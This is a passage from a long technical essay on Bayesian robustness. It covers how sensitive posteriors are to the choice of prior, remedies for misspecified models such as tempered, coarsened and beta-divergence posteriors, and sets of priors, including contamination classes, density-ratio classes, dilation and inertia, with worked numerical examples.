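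The choice of distance matters most when the unknown is a whole curve or image. Suppose one prior makes the unknown an infinite sequence of independent normal numbers with variance 1, and another uses variance 1.01. The total variation distance between these almost identical-looking priors is 1, the maximum, because averaging the squares of all the numbers would reveal which prior produced them. A limit on the posterior's change based on total variation is therefore useless. The distance is also 1 when a program replaces a continuous prior with a finite list of random draws.

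Garbuno-Iñigo, Helin and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Posterior Perturbation Analysis with Integral Probability Metrics*, prove limits that cover such cases. Sprungk's limit for Wasserstein distance requires a likelihood with a bounded slope, which excludes many physical models. They drop that requirement by measuring the change in the prior more strictly than the change in the posterior, so that moving prior probability counts for more where the likelihood is steep. In one application, the prior is a standard model for random curves with two adjustable settings, and the distance between posteriors is at most a constant times the total change in those settings.

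Their limit for priors made of N random draws is less reassuring. With fewer than four unknowns, it shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many draws. With 20 unknowns, it takes about a million times as many. The limit also contains a factor that becomes enormous when measurements are precise. For one unknown and a measurement of zero, it is about 7 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and about 10^87 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

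Real calculations can do much better than that. With a standard normal prior and the more precise measurement, about 800 of 10,000 draws fall within 0.1 of the best-fitting value, enough for a usable estimate. But the limit is a correct guide to when to worry. Garbuno-Iñigo and colleagues point out that their constants grow without bound as the evidence approaches zero, which happens when the likelihood is concentrated where the prior has little probability. They regard this as a form of brittleness.

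The same metrics are also useful in Bayesian experimental design, where an analyst chooses, before any data arrive, the experiment she expects to change her beliefs the most. She usually measures that change by KL divergence. Wu, Liang and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Expected Information Gain*, use integral probability metrics instead. They prove that, if the noise is smooth enough, a small change in the prior then changes an experiment's value by at most a constant times the size of that change.

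They illustrate the weakness of KL divergence with a standard normal distribution and a copy in which 1% of the probability has moved to a narrow peak at 10. The total variation distance between them is about 0.01 and the Wasserstein distance about 0.1, but the KL divergence from the copy to the original is about 0.46, nearly all of it due to the peak. A sample of 1,000 from the copy contains about ten values from the peak, give or take three, and estimates of the divergence rise and fall almost exactly with that count. But the more stable measures do not always lead to a different choice. With ten observations to divide between two versions of a product, Wu and colleagues found that an even split was best under both KL divergence and Wasserstein distance.

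Their limit on the effect of the prior has no factor of 1/Z, because the value of an experiment is an average over possible datasets, weighted by their evidence, and this weighting cancels the division by evidence in Bayes' rule. A similar calculation applies to total variation distance. If two priors are t apart, an analyst who holds one of them expects the posteriors to be at most 2t apart, however much data she collects. The woman with the million coins expects an average gap of about a millionth between her posterior and her colleague's, since they will disagree only if the coin is the odd one. But she calculates that average with her own prior, so a small average doesn't rule out a large gap if she is holding the odd coin, which her prior made almost impossible.

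## Can the updating rule be changed to tolerate a wrong model?

More data usually correct a bad prior but not a wrong model, because the analyst applies the same wrong model to every new observation.

Suppose an analyst believes that her coin lands heads either 50% or 80% of the time, and gives the 80% option a prior probability of one in a million. The coin actually lands heads 70% of the time. Each flip multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by about 1.056 on average, so the two options are typically equally probable after about 260 flips. After 1,000, she is practically certain that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. Her prior no longer matters by then, but she will keep expecting 80% heads however many more times she flips the coin.

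The posterior settles on 80% because that distribution is closer to the true one in KL divergence (0.028, against 0.082 for the fair coin). Owhadi and colleagues explain that, more generally, when the model is wrong and regularity conditions hold, the posterior converges to the parameter value that minimises the KL divergence from the data-generating distribution to the model.

The closest distribution can still be badly wrong about what the analyst wants to know. In the extreme case from the first section, the data take the value 0 with probability 35/36, and 6 or −6 with probability 1/72 each. A fitted normal curve then understates the probability of an outcome at least six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 10⁷.

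A milder departure is harder to notice. If 1% of the measurements are three times as noisy as the rest, a hundred measurements would typically include only one of the noisy ones. Yet the six-sigma probability is then about 0.0004, or 190,000 times what the normal curve gives. Every normal curve gives the same six-sigma probability, so the analyst was certain of her answer before she saw any data, and no data can change it.

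### Intervals with the wrong width

Sometimes the closest parameter value is the one the analyst wants, but the posterior is still too narrow or too wide. Suppose she estimates a mean from n measurements and assumes their variance is 1 when it is 4. Her posterior has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, while the typical error of her estimate is 2/√n. Her 95% *credible interval*, the range to which the posterior gives a probability of 95%, contains the true mean only 67% of the time. This percentage is the same for a million measurements as for a hundred.

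The general formula uses two numbers. H is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood of one observation, at the closest parameter value. J is the variance of its slope there, from one observation to the next. With a lot of data,

posterior variance ≈ H⁻¹ / n

actual variance of the estimate ≈ H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n

With several parameters, H and J are matrices, and the second expression is called the *sandwich covariance* because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model is right, H equals J and the two variances agree. In the example, H is 1 and J is 4.

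*Variational bagging* (2025) notes that credible sets from a misspecified model cannot be expected to contain the target at their stated rate. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) points out that the actual rate can be too high or too low. For example, if the model assumes a variance of 1 but the real variance is 1/4, the 95% interval contains the mean 99.99% of the time.

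Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews methods that give the posterior the sandwich covariance. She cites a result that, in large samples, decisions based on a normal distribution with this covariance, centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, have a lower expected loss than decisions based on the ordinary posterior. But the sandwich covariance corrects only the posterior's width, so an analyst who has settled on the 80% coin, or on a normal curve with the wrong tails, gets an interval with a more accurate width around the same wrong value.

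In an example this simple, she should just treat the variance as unknown. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of these problems, but says it can be harder to interpret and compute, and that even very complex models can be misspecified.

### Bayes' rule as a trade-off

A posterior normally gives the probability that each θ generated the data. If no θ did, it is unclear what those probabilities mean. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, justify the posterior in another way. Among all distributions q over θ, Bayes' rule picks the one that minimises

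(average of −log p(y | θ) under q) + (KL divergence from q to the prior)

The first term is large if q favours values that fit the data badly, and the second is large if q is far from the prior. In the bag of 102 coins, after ten heads, keeping the prior unchanged gives a total of 6.86, because almost all the coins are fair and fit the data badly. Putting all the probability on the odd coin gives 4.62, all of it from the second term. The posterior, with 91% on the odd coin, gives 4.53. No distribution gives a lower total, because the total equals the KL divergence from q to the posterior, minus the logarithm of the evidence.

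Nothing in this trade-off requires the model to be true, and the first term need not involve a likelihood at all. Bissiri and colleagues replace −log p(y | θ) with any loss ℓ(θ, y) that measures how badly θ fits the data. The minimum is then the *generalised posterior*,

p(θ) × exp(−ℓ(θ, y)) / (a constant that makes the total one)

Someone who wants only the median of a population can use the sum of the distances |θ − y| without modeling the rest of the distribution.

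Bissiri and colleagues require that updating on two batches of data in turn give the same answer as updating on both at once. They prove that, if a posterior is judged by the sum of its expected loss and its distance from the prior, that distance must be measured by KL divergence. The proof assumes that a valid update exists and depends only on the loss and the prior. According to Jewson, the posterior remains valid under a wrong model if one agrees that this sum is a good measure of a posterior's suitability. The resulting posterior does not give the probability that some θ is true.

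### Tempering the likelihood

The simplest change is to raise the likelihood to a power w, which multiplies the first term of the trade-off by w. This gives a *tempered posterior*, proportional to p(θ) × p(y | θ)^w. Setting w = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting w = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In the example with a real variance of 4, w = 1/4 gives the interval exactly the right width.

A single power of the likelihood cannot give the intervals for every parameter the right coverage. If two unknown means are both modelled with variance 1, but the real variances are 4 and 1, the first mean needs a power of 1/4 and the second a power of 1. One formula in Bochkina's review gives 0.625, and with that power the 95% intervals would contain the first mean 78% of the time and the second 99% of the time. Jewson describes other methods that match the whole sandwich covariance by adjusting the curvature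 of the log-likelihood in each direction.

In the regressions simulated for *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), the method used to choose the likelihood's power affected the spread of the posterior and hardly changed the error of the estimate. But tempering also corrects a poor estimate in some problems, such as the one Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) constructed in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

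The simulation used a regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other variables plus normal noise. Only the first four of the 50 available variables mattered, each with a weight of 0.1. The prior covered models that used the first p variables, for every p from 0 to 50. When the model was right, the noise had a variance of 1/40 at every data point. In the other condition, a coin toss decided whether each point was "easy", with every variable and the outcome exactly zero, or had a noise variance of 1/20. The average variance was still 1/40, but the model wrongly assumed that the noise variance was the same at every point.

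Ordinary Bayesian inference performed excellently with the right model, but with the wrong one, averaged over 30 runs, it chose models with far too many variables, predicted badly, and underestimated its errors. This happened even though the setup looks harmless, since there are no outliers, the easy points lie exactly on the correct regression line, and the correct weights are still the closest in KL divergence. A longer report on the same work, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), adds that Bayesian inference recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed even larger ones when 100 variables were available. They suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, but have not proved this.

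The easy points cause the trouble because they reward a small noise variance. A complicated model can fit some of the noise in the other points, which lowers its estimate of the noise variance, and halving the standard deviation of the noise doubles the likelihood of every easy point. Many different complicated fits pass close to zero at the easy points and disagree elsewhere. The average of their predictive distributions is therefore narrow at the easy points and wide elsewhere, which makes it closer to the true distribution than any single member of the model class. The average predicts well by the logarithmic score, although each fit is poor and the average gives bad estimates of the outcome. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*.

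Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the power as follows:

1. Take a list of candidate powers: 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), about 0.004.
2. For each power, go through the data in order and calculate the tempered posterior from the points so far.
3. Score that posterior on the next point, by averaging −log p(next outcome | θ) over it.
4. Add up the scores and choose the power with the smallest total.

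The order of operations in the third step matters. Suppose two values of θ have equal posterior weight and give the next outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging the probabilities before taking the negative logarithm gives a score of 0.69, whereas averaging the two negative logarithms gives 1.20. The evidence is based on the first score, which can be low for a mixture of bad fits that happens to predict well. Choosing the power by that score gave values close to 1 and did not help. The second score is low only if most of the posterior weight is on values that predict well individually.

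SafeBayes predicted slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was right and far better when it was wrong. In a simpler version with 100 data points, the chosen power was about 0.4. A small power slows learning. The guaranteed rate of convergence is proportional to the power, so at 0.4 the same guarantee takes roughly two and a half times as much data as at a power of 1.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that the data in their simulation were "evilly chosen", and the effect shrinks when the easy points have some noise of their own and lie elsewhere. Outside simulations, *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) reports two real data sets on which standard Bayesian regressions did poorly and a smaller power helped. Bochkina attributes the original failure largely to the settings of the prior, but her calculation doesn't explain the result, because it has no noiseless points and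 sets one parameter of the prior for the noise to 40 where the experiment used 1/40. Tempering isn't a general cure either, since Grünwald and van Ommen say in a supplement that SafeBayes can't fix some problems caused by a wrong model.

### Conditioning on data near those observed

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, reach a tempered posterior by a different argument. They treat the recorded data as a slightly corrupted copy of ideal data that follow the model exactly. Their *coarsened posterior* conditions on the two datasets being close, whereas Bayes' rule conditions on them being equal, which is false if there was any corruption.

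They measure closeness by the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and the ideal ones. The analyst rarely knows how much corruption to allow, so the limit gets a prior of its own, an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The coarsened posterior is then approximately a tempered posterior with power

w = α / (α + n)

so n observations count as nα/(α + n). With α = 100, 10,000 observations count as about 99, and no amount of data ever counts as more than 100. The derivation is sound for data with finitely many possible values. For continuous data, Miller and Dunson call it heuristic.

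In their main illustration, an experimenter asks whether a coin is fair. The coin is fair, but recording errors raise the share of heads to 51%. She gives "exactly fair" a prior probability of one half and otherwise spreads her prior evenly over all biases. If she wants to tolerate errors of about ε = 0.02, Miller and Dunson suggest α = 1/(2ε²), or 1,250. Their formulas give these probabilities that the coin is fair when exactly 51% of the recorded flips are heads:

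| Flips | Count as | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 1,235 | 0.0000005 | 0.96 |

The ordinary posterior eventually rejects a hypothesis that is true for practical purposes. The coarsened posterior can still detect a large bias. If 56% of 100,000 flips are heads, it assigns a probability of about 0.4% to the coin being fair.

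Miller and Dunson also apply the method to sorting data into groups. Their data come from two groups with lopsided distributions, but the model assumes that each group follows a normal curve. As the sample grows, the ordinary posterior uses more and more normal curves to reproduce the lopsided shapes and no longer identifies the two real groups, while the coarsened posterior converges on two groups.

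The main disadvantage, which they acknowledge, is that the posterior can be too wide if the model is better than expected. With α = 100 and a million measurements from a correct normal model, the estimate of the mean is still accurate, but the interval is about a hundred times too wide. The method also fails the requirement that Bissiri and colleagues imposed. With α = 100, 200 measurements count as 67 if the analyst coarsens them together, but as 100 if she coarsens them in two batches of 100. She therefore has to keep the raw data and redo the analysis whenever new data arrive.

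The tempered version of coarsening does not protect against the notched models of the brittleness theorems, because a likelihood of zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Conditioning literally on nearby data can help, if nearness is measured by how far the measurements would have to move. Ideal data just outside a notch then also count, so a notch a millionth wide hardly matters. Miller and Dunson allow distances of this kind, including Wasserstein distance, but the convenient formula for the power applies only to KL divergence.

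### Losses that limit the effect of outliers

Tempering reduces the weight of all the data equally, so an outlier has as much influence relative to the other measurements as before. With nine measurements scattered evenly around 0 and a tenth at 10, the posterior under a normal model and a very wide prior peaks at about 1 for any reasonable power. Jewson traces this to the logarithm, because −log p(y | θ) grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, which shifts the posterior strongly toward values of θ that avoid making any single observation very improbable.

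The traditional Bayesian remedy is a model with heavier tails. Ghosh and Basu (2017), in *A General Robust Bayes Pseudo-Posterior*, keep the model and change the loss. Theirs comes from the *beta-divergence*, or density power divergence, an alternative to KL divergence. For one observation y and a model density f, the loss is

ℓ(θ, y) = −(f(y | θ)^β − 1)/β + (1/(1 + β)) × ∫ f(x | θ)^(1+β) dx

As β approaches zero, this becomes −log f plus a constant, which gives the ordinary posterior. For a normal curve with a known variance, the integral is the same for every mean, so only the first part matters, and it is bounded. The influence on the estimate of an observation r standard deviations from the proposed mean is multiplied by exp(−βr²/2). With β = 0.5, that factor is 0.37 at two standard deviations, 0.11 at three and 0.002 at five. In the example with ten measurements, the main peak moves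 from 1 to almost exactly 0.

Other losses work similarly. Jewson's review covers the Hellinger and total variation distances, which are impractical with many variables because they require a separate estimate of the data's density, and scores that don't need this estimate. It also covers measures that compare the data with simulations from the model, for use when the model's likelihood can't be calculated. Many of these losses lead to the same parameter value when the model is right but generally lead to different values when it is wrong, so the choice of loss partly determines what the analyst is estimating.

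Ignoring outliers is also the wrong approach for some questions. In the earlier example where 1% of the measurements were three times as noisy, a beta-divergence fit would describe the other 99% very well but understate the chance of an extreme outcome. Outliers are the most useful data for someone designing a dam, who might do better to leave the posterior unchanged and choose a dam height that performs acceptably under many distributions near the fitted one.

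### What the new rules cost

A bounded loss wastes information when the model is right. For the mean of a normal distribution, the beta-divergence estimate with β = 0.5 has a variance about 19% higher than the ordinary estimate, so it takes about 19% more measurements to reach the same accuracy. With β = 1, it takes about 54% more.

The scale of the loss is a more awkward problem because nothing fixes it, whereas the scale of a likelihood is fixed by the requirement that probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the loss by ten leaves the best-fitting value unchanged but makes the posterior about √10 times narrower. The scale of the beta-divergence loss also depends on the units of the data. If an analyst using β = 0.5 switches from metres to centimetres, every density falls by a factor of 100 and its square root by a factor of 10, so the same data count for a tenth as much.

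*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) requires the loss to be calibrated against the prior, so that the analyst would be willing to bet at the odds her posterior implies. In practice, according to Jewson, most methods multiply the loss by a power w, chosen so that intervals would contain the target about as often as they should in repeated samples. For normal measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.5, w is about 2.4. Without it, the 95% interval would contain the mean 99.8% of the time. SafeBayes sets its power for prediction instead, and Miller and Dunson set theirs from a guess about corruption. These approaches differ on how much robustness to ask for, and Jewson describes the field as new and fast-moving.

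All these methods still start from a single prior, but coarsening limits one kind of sensitivity to it. In the normal example of the previous section, the factor 1/Z, which bounds how much a small change in the prior can grow, rose from about 10 after 100 measurements to about 1,000 after a million. With coarsening at α = 100, it stays near 10.

But the prior's ordinary influence no longer fades as data accumulate. If the data never count as more than 100 measurements, moving the centre of a normal prior with variance 1 from 0 to 10 shifts the estimate by about 0.1, however many more are collected. A bounded loss also makes an improper flat prior unusable for an unbounded mean, because distant values always keep too much weight for the total to be finite. The expert who could offer only three statements about a response rate would still have to choose one prior, and that choice could matter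 more under a tempered or coarsened rule than under the standard one.

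## What changes when one prior is replaced by a set of priors?

An analyst who cannot justify choosing one prior over similar ones can keep a set of them, update each by Bayes' rule, and report the range of answers. Statisticians call this *robust Bayesian analysis*. James Berger argued for it in 1984 and, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (1994), described it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

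Suppose a patient's prior probability of having some illness is between 0.5% and 2%, and a positive test is 20 times as likely in someone with the illness as in someone without it. At 0.5%, the prior odds are 0.005/0.995. A positive result multiplies the odds by 20, giving about 0.10, or a probability of 9%. At 2%, the same calculation gives 29%. Priors between 0.5% and 2% give posteriors between 9% and 29%.

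If a doctor orders a scan whenever the probability of illness exceeds 5%, the choice of prior doesn't affect the decision, but it does if the threshold is 20%. A second independent positive test would move the range to 67–89%, and a third to 97.6–99.4%. The range of probabilities is widest when the evidence is moderately strong, but the odds at the top are always about four times the odds at the bottom.

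Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger's demanding standard that an answer is good only if any reasonable prior and any reasonable model would give roughly the same one. The example varies only the prior, as most of this literature does. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, admits that imprecision in the model is typically more important than imprecision in the prior, but thinks model selection and hypothesis tests are better ways to deal with it.

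### Is there a true prior inside the set?

The set can be interpreted in two ways. In the first, called *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst has a precise prior, or could arrive at one, and the set contains the candidates she has not yet ruled out. With more thought she might settle on 1.2%, which would give a single posterior of 19.5% instead of a range.

On the other view, her belief has no exact value, and the set describes it completely. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended beliefs of this kind, as did the statistician Peter Walley in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Levi called an unfinished measurement of belief "imprecise" and a belief with no exact value "indeterminate", but most writers now use *imprecise probability* for both.

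A set of priors can be used to test sensitivity or to represent a belief. The calculations are the same, but the set is chosen differently. Pericchi contrasts a class of reasonable priors with a reasonable class of priors. In a sensitivity analysis, every prior in the set must be believable on its own. If the set itself is the belief, only its bounds matter, and it can include priors that nobody would hold individually.

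### Contaminating a prior

The simplest way to build a set is to trust most of a prior and leave the rest open. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study sets of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where π₀ is the prior the analyst elicited, ε is the share of it that she thinks could be wrong, and q is any distribution from some permitted collection. This is an *ε-contamination class*.

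Suppose q can be anything, and the analyst wants the posterior probability of an event A, such as θ being above 1. Let Z be the evidence under π₀ and P the posterior probability of A under π₀. The uncontaminated part adds (1 − ε)Z to the evidence, of which (1 − ε)ZP comes from values inside A. The contamination adds some amount a from inside A and some amount b from outside it. The posterior probability of A is therefore

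[(1 − ε)ZP + a] / [(1 − ε)Z + a + b]

This fraction rises with a and falls with b. To make it as large as possible, put all of q on the value inside A with the highest likelihood. To make it as small as possible, put all of q on the best-fitting value outside A. If those two likelihoods are L(in) and L(out), then

upper bound = [(1 − ε)ZP + ε L(in)] / [(1 − ε)Z + ε L(in)]

lower bound = (1 − ε)ZP / [(1 − ε)Z + ε L(out)]

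In the normal example, with a standard normal prior and four measurements averaging 2, the posterior probability that θ is above 1 is 0.91. With ε = 0.1, the bounds on that probability are 0.78 and 0.96, so the conclusion is fairly robust. If the four measurements average 4, the original posterior gives a probability of 0.67 that θ is above 3, but the bounds are 0.03 and 0.998. They are this wide because the original prior gives very little probability to values near 4. Z, the likelihood averaged over that prior, is therefore only about 0.0007 of the highest likelihood, and the tenth of the prior that is allowed to vary can easily outweigh the rest.

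The most damaging contaminations are spikes at a single value, which few analysts would consider plausible. Berger and Berliner also considered restricting contaminations to symmetric ones with a single peak, and Sivaganesan and Berger worked out the resulting ranges for posterior means, variances and probabilities. In the table below, I take this restriction to mean a single peak at zero.

| Set of priors | θ above 1, measurements average 2 | θ above 3, measurements average 4 |
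|---|---|---|
| Standard normal prior alone | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 10% contamination of any shape | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.03 to 0.998 |
| 10% contamination, symmetric with one peak at zero | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| Density within a factor of 2 | 0.84 to 0.95 | 0.51 to 0.80 |

Even the smoother contaminations leave a wide range of posterior results when the prior and the data conflict. Pericchi notes that this is generally true of sets built around one prior.

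### Limiting the change by a factor

The last row of the table comes from a *density-ratio class*. Each prior in the class is the density of π₀ multiplied by a weight that can vary with θ between 1 and k, then rescaled to have total probability one. The posterior odds of an event are highest when the weight is k inside the event and 1 outside it, which multiplies the posterior odds under π₀ by k. They are lowest when the weights are swapped, which divides those odds by k.

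Bayes' rule multiplies the density at each θ by its likelihood and does not change the weights, so the posteriors form a density-ratio class with the same k, whatever the data. The set of priors for the illness is one such class, with k of about 2, which is why the highest odds stayed within a factor of four of the lowest.

DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, proved this in general and showed that, under weak conditions, the upper and lower estimates converge to the truth as data accumulate. With a lot of data, the posterior mean can vary by a fixed number of posterior standard deviations, about 0.28 in either direction for k = 2 and a normal posterior. In the normal example, the posterior mean is 1.6 ± 0.12 after four measurements, and the margin would shrink to about 0.014 after 400.

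The density-ratio class gives stable results, but it excludes some priors that the contamination class includes. One example is a mixture of 90% of a normal curve and 10% of a Cauchy distribution. No density-ratio class around the normal curve contains this mixture, however large k is, because the ratio of the densities has no upper limit in the tails. The narrow range of 0.51 to 0.80 in the table therefore depends on trusting the normal prior's tails to within a factor of two, though an expert's statements give the least information about the tails. Pericchi also warns that the limits can be very hard to assess. He describes one proposal that uses the elicited prior as the lower limit and a flat prior touching its peak as the upper limit, which does allow heavier tails.

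### Fixing only a few features

Accepting every prior that agrees with what the expert said might seem more honest. The expert on response rates gave a 25% chance of a rate below 0.20, 60% below 0.35 and 80% below 0.50. Statisticians call the set of all priors with these probabilities a *quantile class*.

If four of ten patients then respond, the posterior probability of a rate above 0.50 ranges from 0 to 36%, although the expert's prior probability was exactly 20%. The lower bound comes from a prior that puts all of that 20% on a rate of exactly 1, which the first patient who doesn't respond rules out. The upper bound comes from a prior that puts the 20% just above 0.50, the 25% assigned to rates below 0.20 on exactly zero, and the remaining probability on the worst-fitting value in each interval. Pericchi says that quantile classes suit elicitation but admit "very wild priors" unless the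 analyst also restricts their shape.

A *moment class* fixes averages instead. Suppose an analyst specifies only that a coin's expected chance of heads is 1/2. One prior in the class splits almost all its probability between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, and puts the last millionth on a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time. Once she has seen both a head and a tail, only the last coin is still possible under this prior. Even after 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is 99.9% under this prior and 0.1% under another in the class.

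If she also fixes the average squared chance at 1/3, the posterior mean after one head is 2/3 for every prior in the class. More generally, if she fixes the first k moments, she gets a single posterior mean after each of the first k − 1 flips and a range after that.

So the classes differ in whether they allow the extreme behaviour of the brittleness theorems:

- Moment classes do, even for coins, if the analyst fixes only the expected chance. For continuous data, the finite-information theorem shows that fixing several moments does not help.
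- Quantile classes can, when they leave enough of the data distribution open. If the analyst fixes only probabilities for the mean of a continuous measurement, the same theorem applies.
- Contaminating the prior for θ does not, as long as the likelihood stays fixed, because Sprungk's limit on the effect of a changed prior applies.
- Density-ratio classes of priors do not. A notched data distribution had no probability under the original prior, and multiplying zero by k leaves zero.

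Contaminating the data distributions, unlike a notch, works by making the data more probable under the favoured values of θ. In the normal example, suppose someone replaces 1% of each curve centred above 4 with equal lumps of probability at the four recorded values. If the resolution δ is a millionth, each recorded interval has a probability of at least 0.0025 under those curves and at most 0.0000008 under all the others. Values of θ above 4 had a prior probability of 0.00003, but they now get almost all of the posterior probability.

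Owhadi and colleagues conclude that brittleness appears inherent to classical sensitivity analysis when information is finite. The density-ratio class shows that the shape of the set of priors also matters. But an analyst who uses this class rules out every kind of data distribution missing from her original model.

### When an observation widens the range

The range can also grow in a way that looks paradoxical. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) gives a simple example, following their systematic study of the year before. Someone flips a coin twice. The analyst knows that each flip has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads but knows nothing about how the flips are related. The person flipping might be able to make the second flip match the first.

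Let c be the probability that both flips land heads. It can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If the first flip lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is c divided by 1/2, or 2c. If the first lands tails, it is 1 − 2c. With c = 1/2 the flips always match, with c = 0 they never do, and with c = 1/4 they are independent.

Before the first flip, the analyst's probability of heads on the second flip is exactly 1/2. After she sees the first flip, that probability widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, whether the first flip was heads or tails. This is dilation again, as in the moment example of the brittleness theorems, but with only two coin flips. How much the range widens depends on what she knows about the connection between the flips. If she knew that c was between 0.2 and 0.3, the range would widen only to 0.4–0.6.

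One argument that dilation is irrational concerns the value of information. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that someone with a single prior never expects to make worse decisions by looking at free evidence first. Suppose the analyst can take a bet that wins 11 if the second flip lands heads and loses 10 otherwise. Its expected gain is 0.5 under every prior in her set, but after she sees the first flip, it ranges from −10 to 11. If she accepts only bets with a positive expected gain under every prior, she would take the bet before seeing the first flip but refuse it afterward, however that flip landed.

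The philosopher Roger White gave another argument in 2010, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out. It concerns a claim X about which you know nothing. White writes X on one side of a fair coin and not-X on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He has painted over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He flips it, and it lands with X showing. What is the probability that it landed heads?

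If X is true, the coin must have landed heads, and if X is false, tails. So your probability for heads is now the same as your probability for X, which is the whole range from 0 to 1. You would have the same range if not-X had come up. White argues that if you know what your opinion will be after either result, you should hold that opinion already, but before the flip you gave heads a probability of exactly 1/2.

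Defenders of imprecise probability reply that each prior in the set obeys White's principle, because its average over the two possible results equals its current probability. In the two-flip example, the average of 2c and 1 − 2c is 1/2 for every c. They also reply that the states after heads and after tails are different, even though both give the range from 0 to 1. A prior that moves up when the first flip lands heads moves down when it lands tails, which the interval alone does not show.

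In a published discussion of Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, Constantinos Goutis argued that the analyst knew very little about the two events jointly from the start, and that dilation reveals this uncertainty without adding to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point with a group of people who each have a precise opinion about X. They would all give heads a probability of 1/2 before the flip and disagree after it, though none of them would have reasoned badly.

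These replies deal well with the complaint that the evidence is irrelevant, since someone who gave X a probability of 0.9 should certainly move to 0.9 for heads. Refusing to look is not obviously safer, because an analyst who keeps quoting even odds on the second flip will lose every time to someone who saw the first and knows that the flips match. But the bet is still a problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, dilation undermines Good's result to some extent. Wasserman and his coauthor on the 1994 paper disagreed about how serious the problem was. Wasserman found it unacceptable that someone could accept a bet now but reject it after every possible result.

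Further elicitation can in principle narrow c and remove the dilation if the set of priors represents an unfinished search for a single prior, but not if the belief itself is indeterminate.

### How common is dilation?

For a continuous base prior, every ε-contamination class dilates some event, however small ε is. Wasserman and Seidenfeld proved that, among sets that treat all parts of a uniform distribution alike, only density-ratio classes never dilate any event. They conclude that dilation depends on the shape of the set, not its size.

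Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine whether dilation can be avoided by restricting which sets of priors count as reasonable or by changing the updating rule. The restriction is hard to maintain because, as Wasserman and Seidenfeld show, if any event has an imprecise probability, adding fair coins independent of it always creates another event that dilates. A density-ratio class avoids this only because it makes the coins' probabilities and their independence slightly imprecise too.

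Ordinary statistical data cause less trouble than these examples, because an observation usually favours some values of θ over others. Suppose an analyst divides the possible values of a coin's chance of heads into ten equal ranges, gives each range a probability of 0.1, and leaves open how that probability is spread within it. After one flip, only the two middle ranges dilate whichever way the coin lands. The probability of the range from 0.4 to 0.5, for example, widens from exactly 0.1 to 0.07–0.11 after heads or 0.09–0.13 after tails.

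Wasserman and Seidenfeld cite real cases of dilation in an expert system and in predictions from an exponential distribution, but have no measure of how often it affects events of practical interest. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation persists in certain robust Bayesian models even as data accumulate.

### Sets that never learn

A set of priors can also be so wide that evidence leaves the range of probabilities unchanged, which is called *inertia*. Suppose the analyst knows nothing about whether the patient is ill and allows every prior probability from 0 to 1. The posterior probabilities then also run from 0 to 1, whatever the test's likelihood ratio.

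Excluding prior probabilities of 0 and 1 from the set does not prevent inertia. A positive test multiplies the odds by 20, so any posterior odds can be reached from a prior with one-twentieth of those odds, and the set contains such a prior. After a hundred positive tests, the required prior odds are much smaller, but the set contains a prior with those odds too. The set as a whole therefore stays inert, even though Cromwell's rule ensures that each prior in it responds to the evidence.

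The set of all priors can still be useful if something else is fixed, such as the probability of the null. In the earlier point-null test, the measurements averaged 2.5 standard errors from zero and the p-value was 0.012. If the null has a prior probability of one half and θ can have any prior under the alternative, the prior least favorable to the null puts all its probability on the observed average. The Bayes factor for the null is then exp(−2.5²/2), or 0.044, so the null's posterior probability is at least 4.2%, more than three times the p-value. Pericchi calls conclusions like this compelling and uncontroversial, but says there are few of them.

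Walley was not troubled by inertia. He called complete ignorance a "rather trivial state of uncertainty", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, and thought nobody should expect much from a model of it. Susanna Rinard similarly argues that the range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief.

Another proposal is to drop the priors under which the evidence was too improbable. In the illness example, a positive test is most probable under the prior that gives illness a probability of 1. If the analyst drops every prior under which a positive test is less than a tenth as probable as that, the posterior probability of illness ranges from 0.53 to 1. If she raises the cut-off to a half, it ranges from 0.95 to 1. The test result now narrows the range, but how much depends on a cut-off that she has no obvious way to choose. She also discards every low prior just because the test was positive,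 which would be a serious mistake if the illness were rare.

### Priors worth two observations

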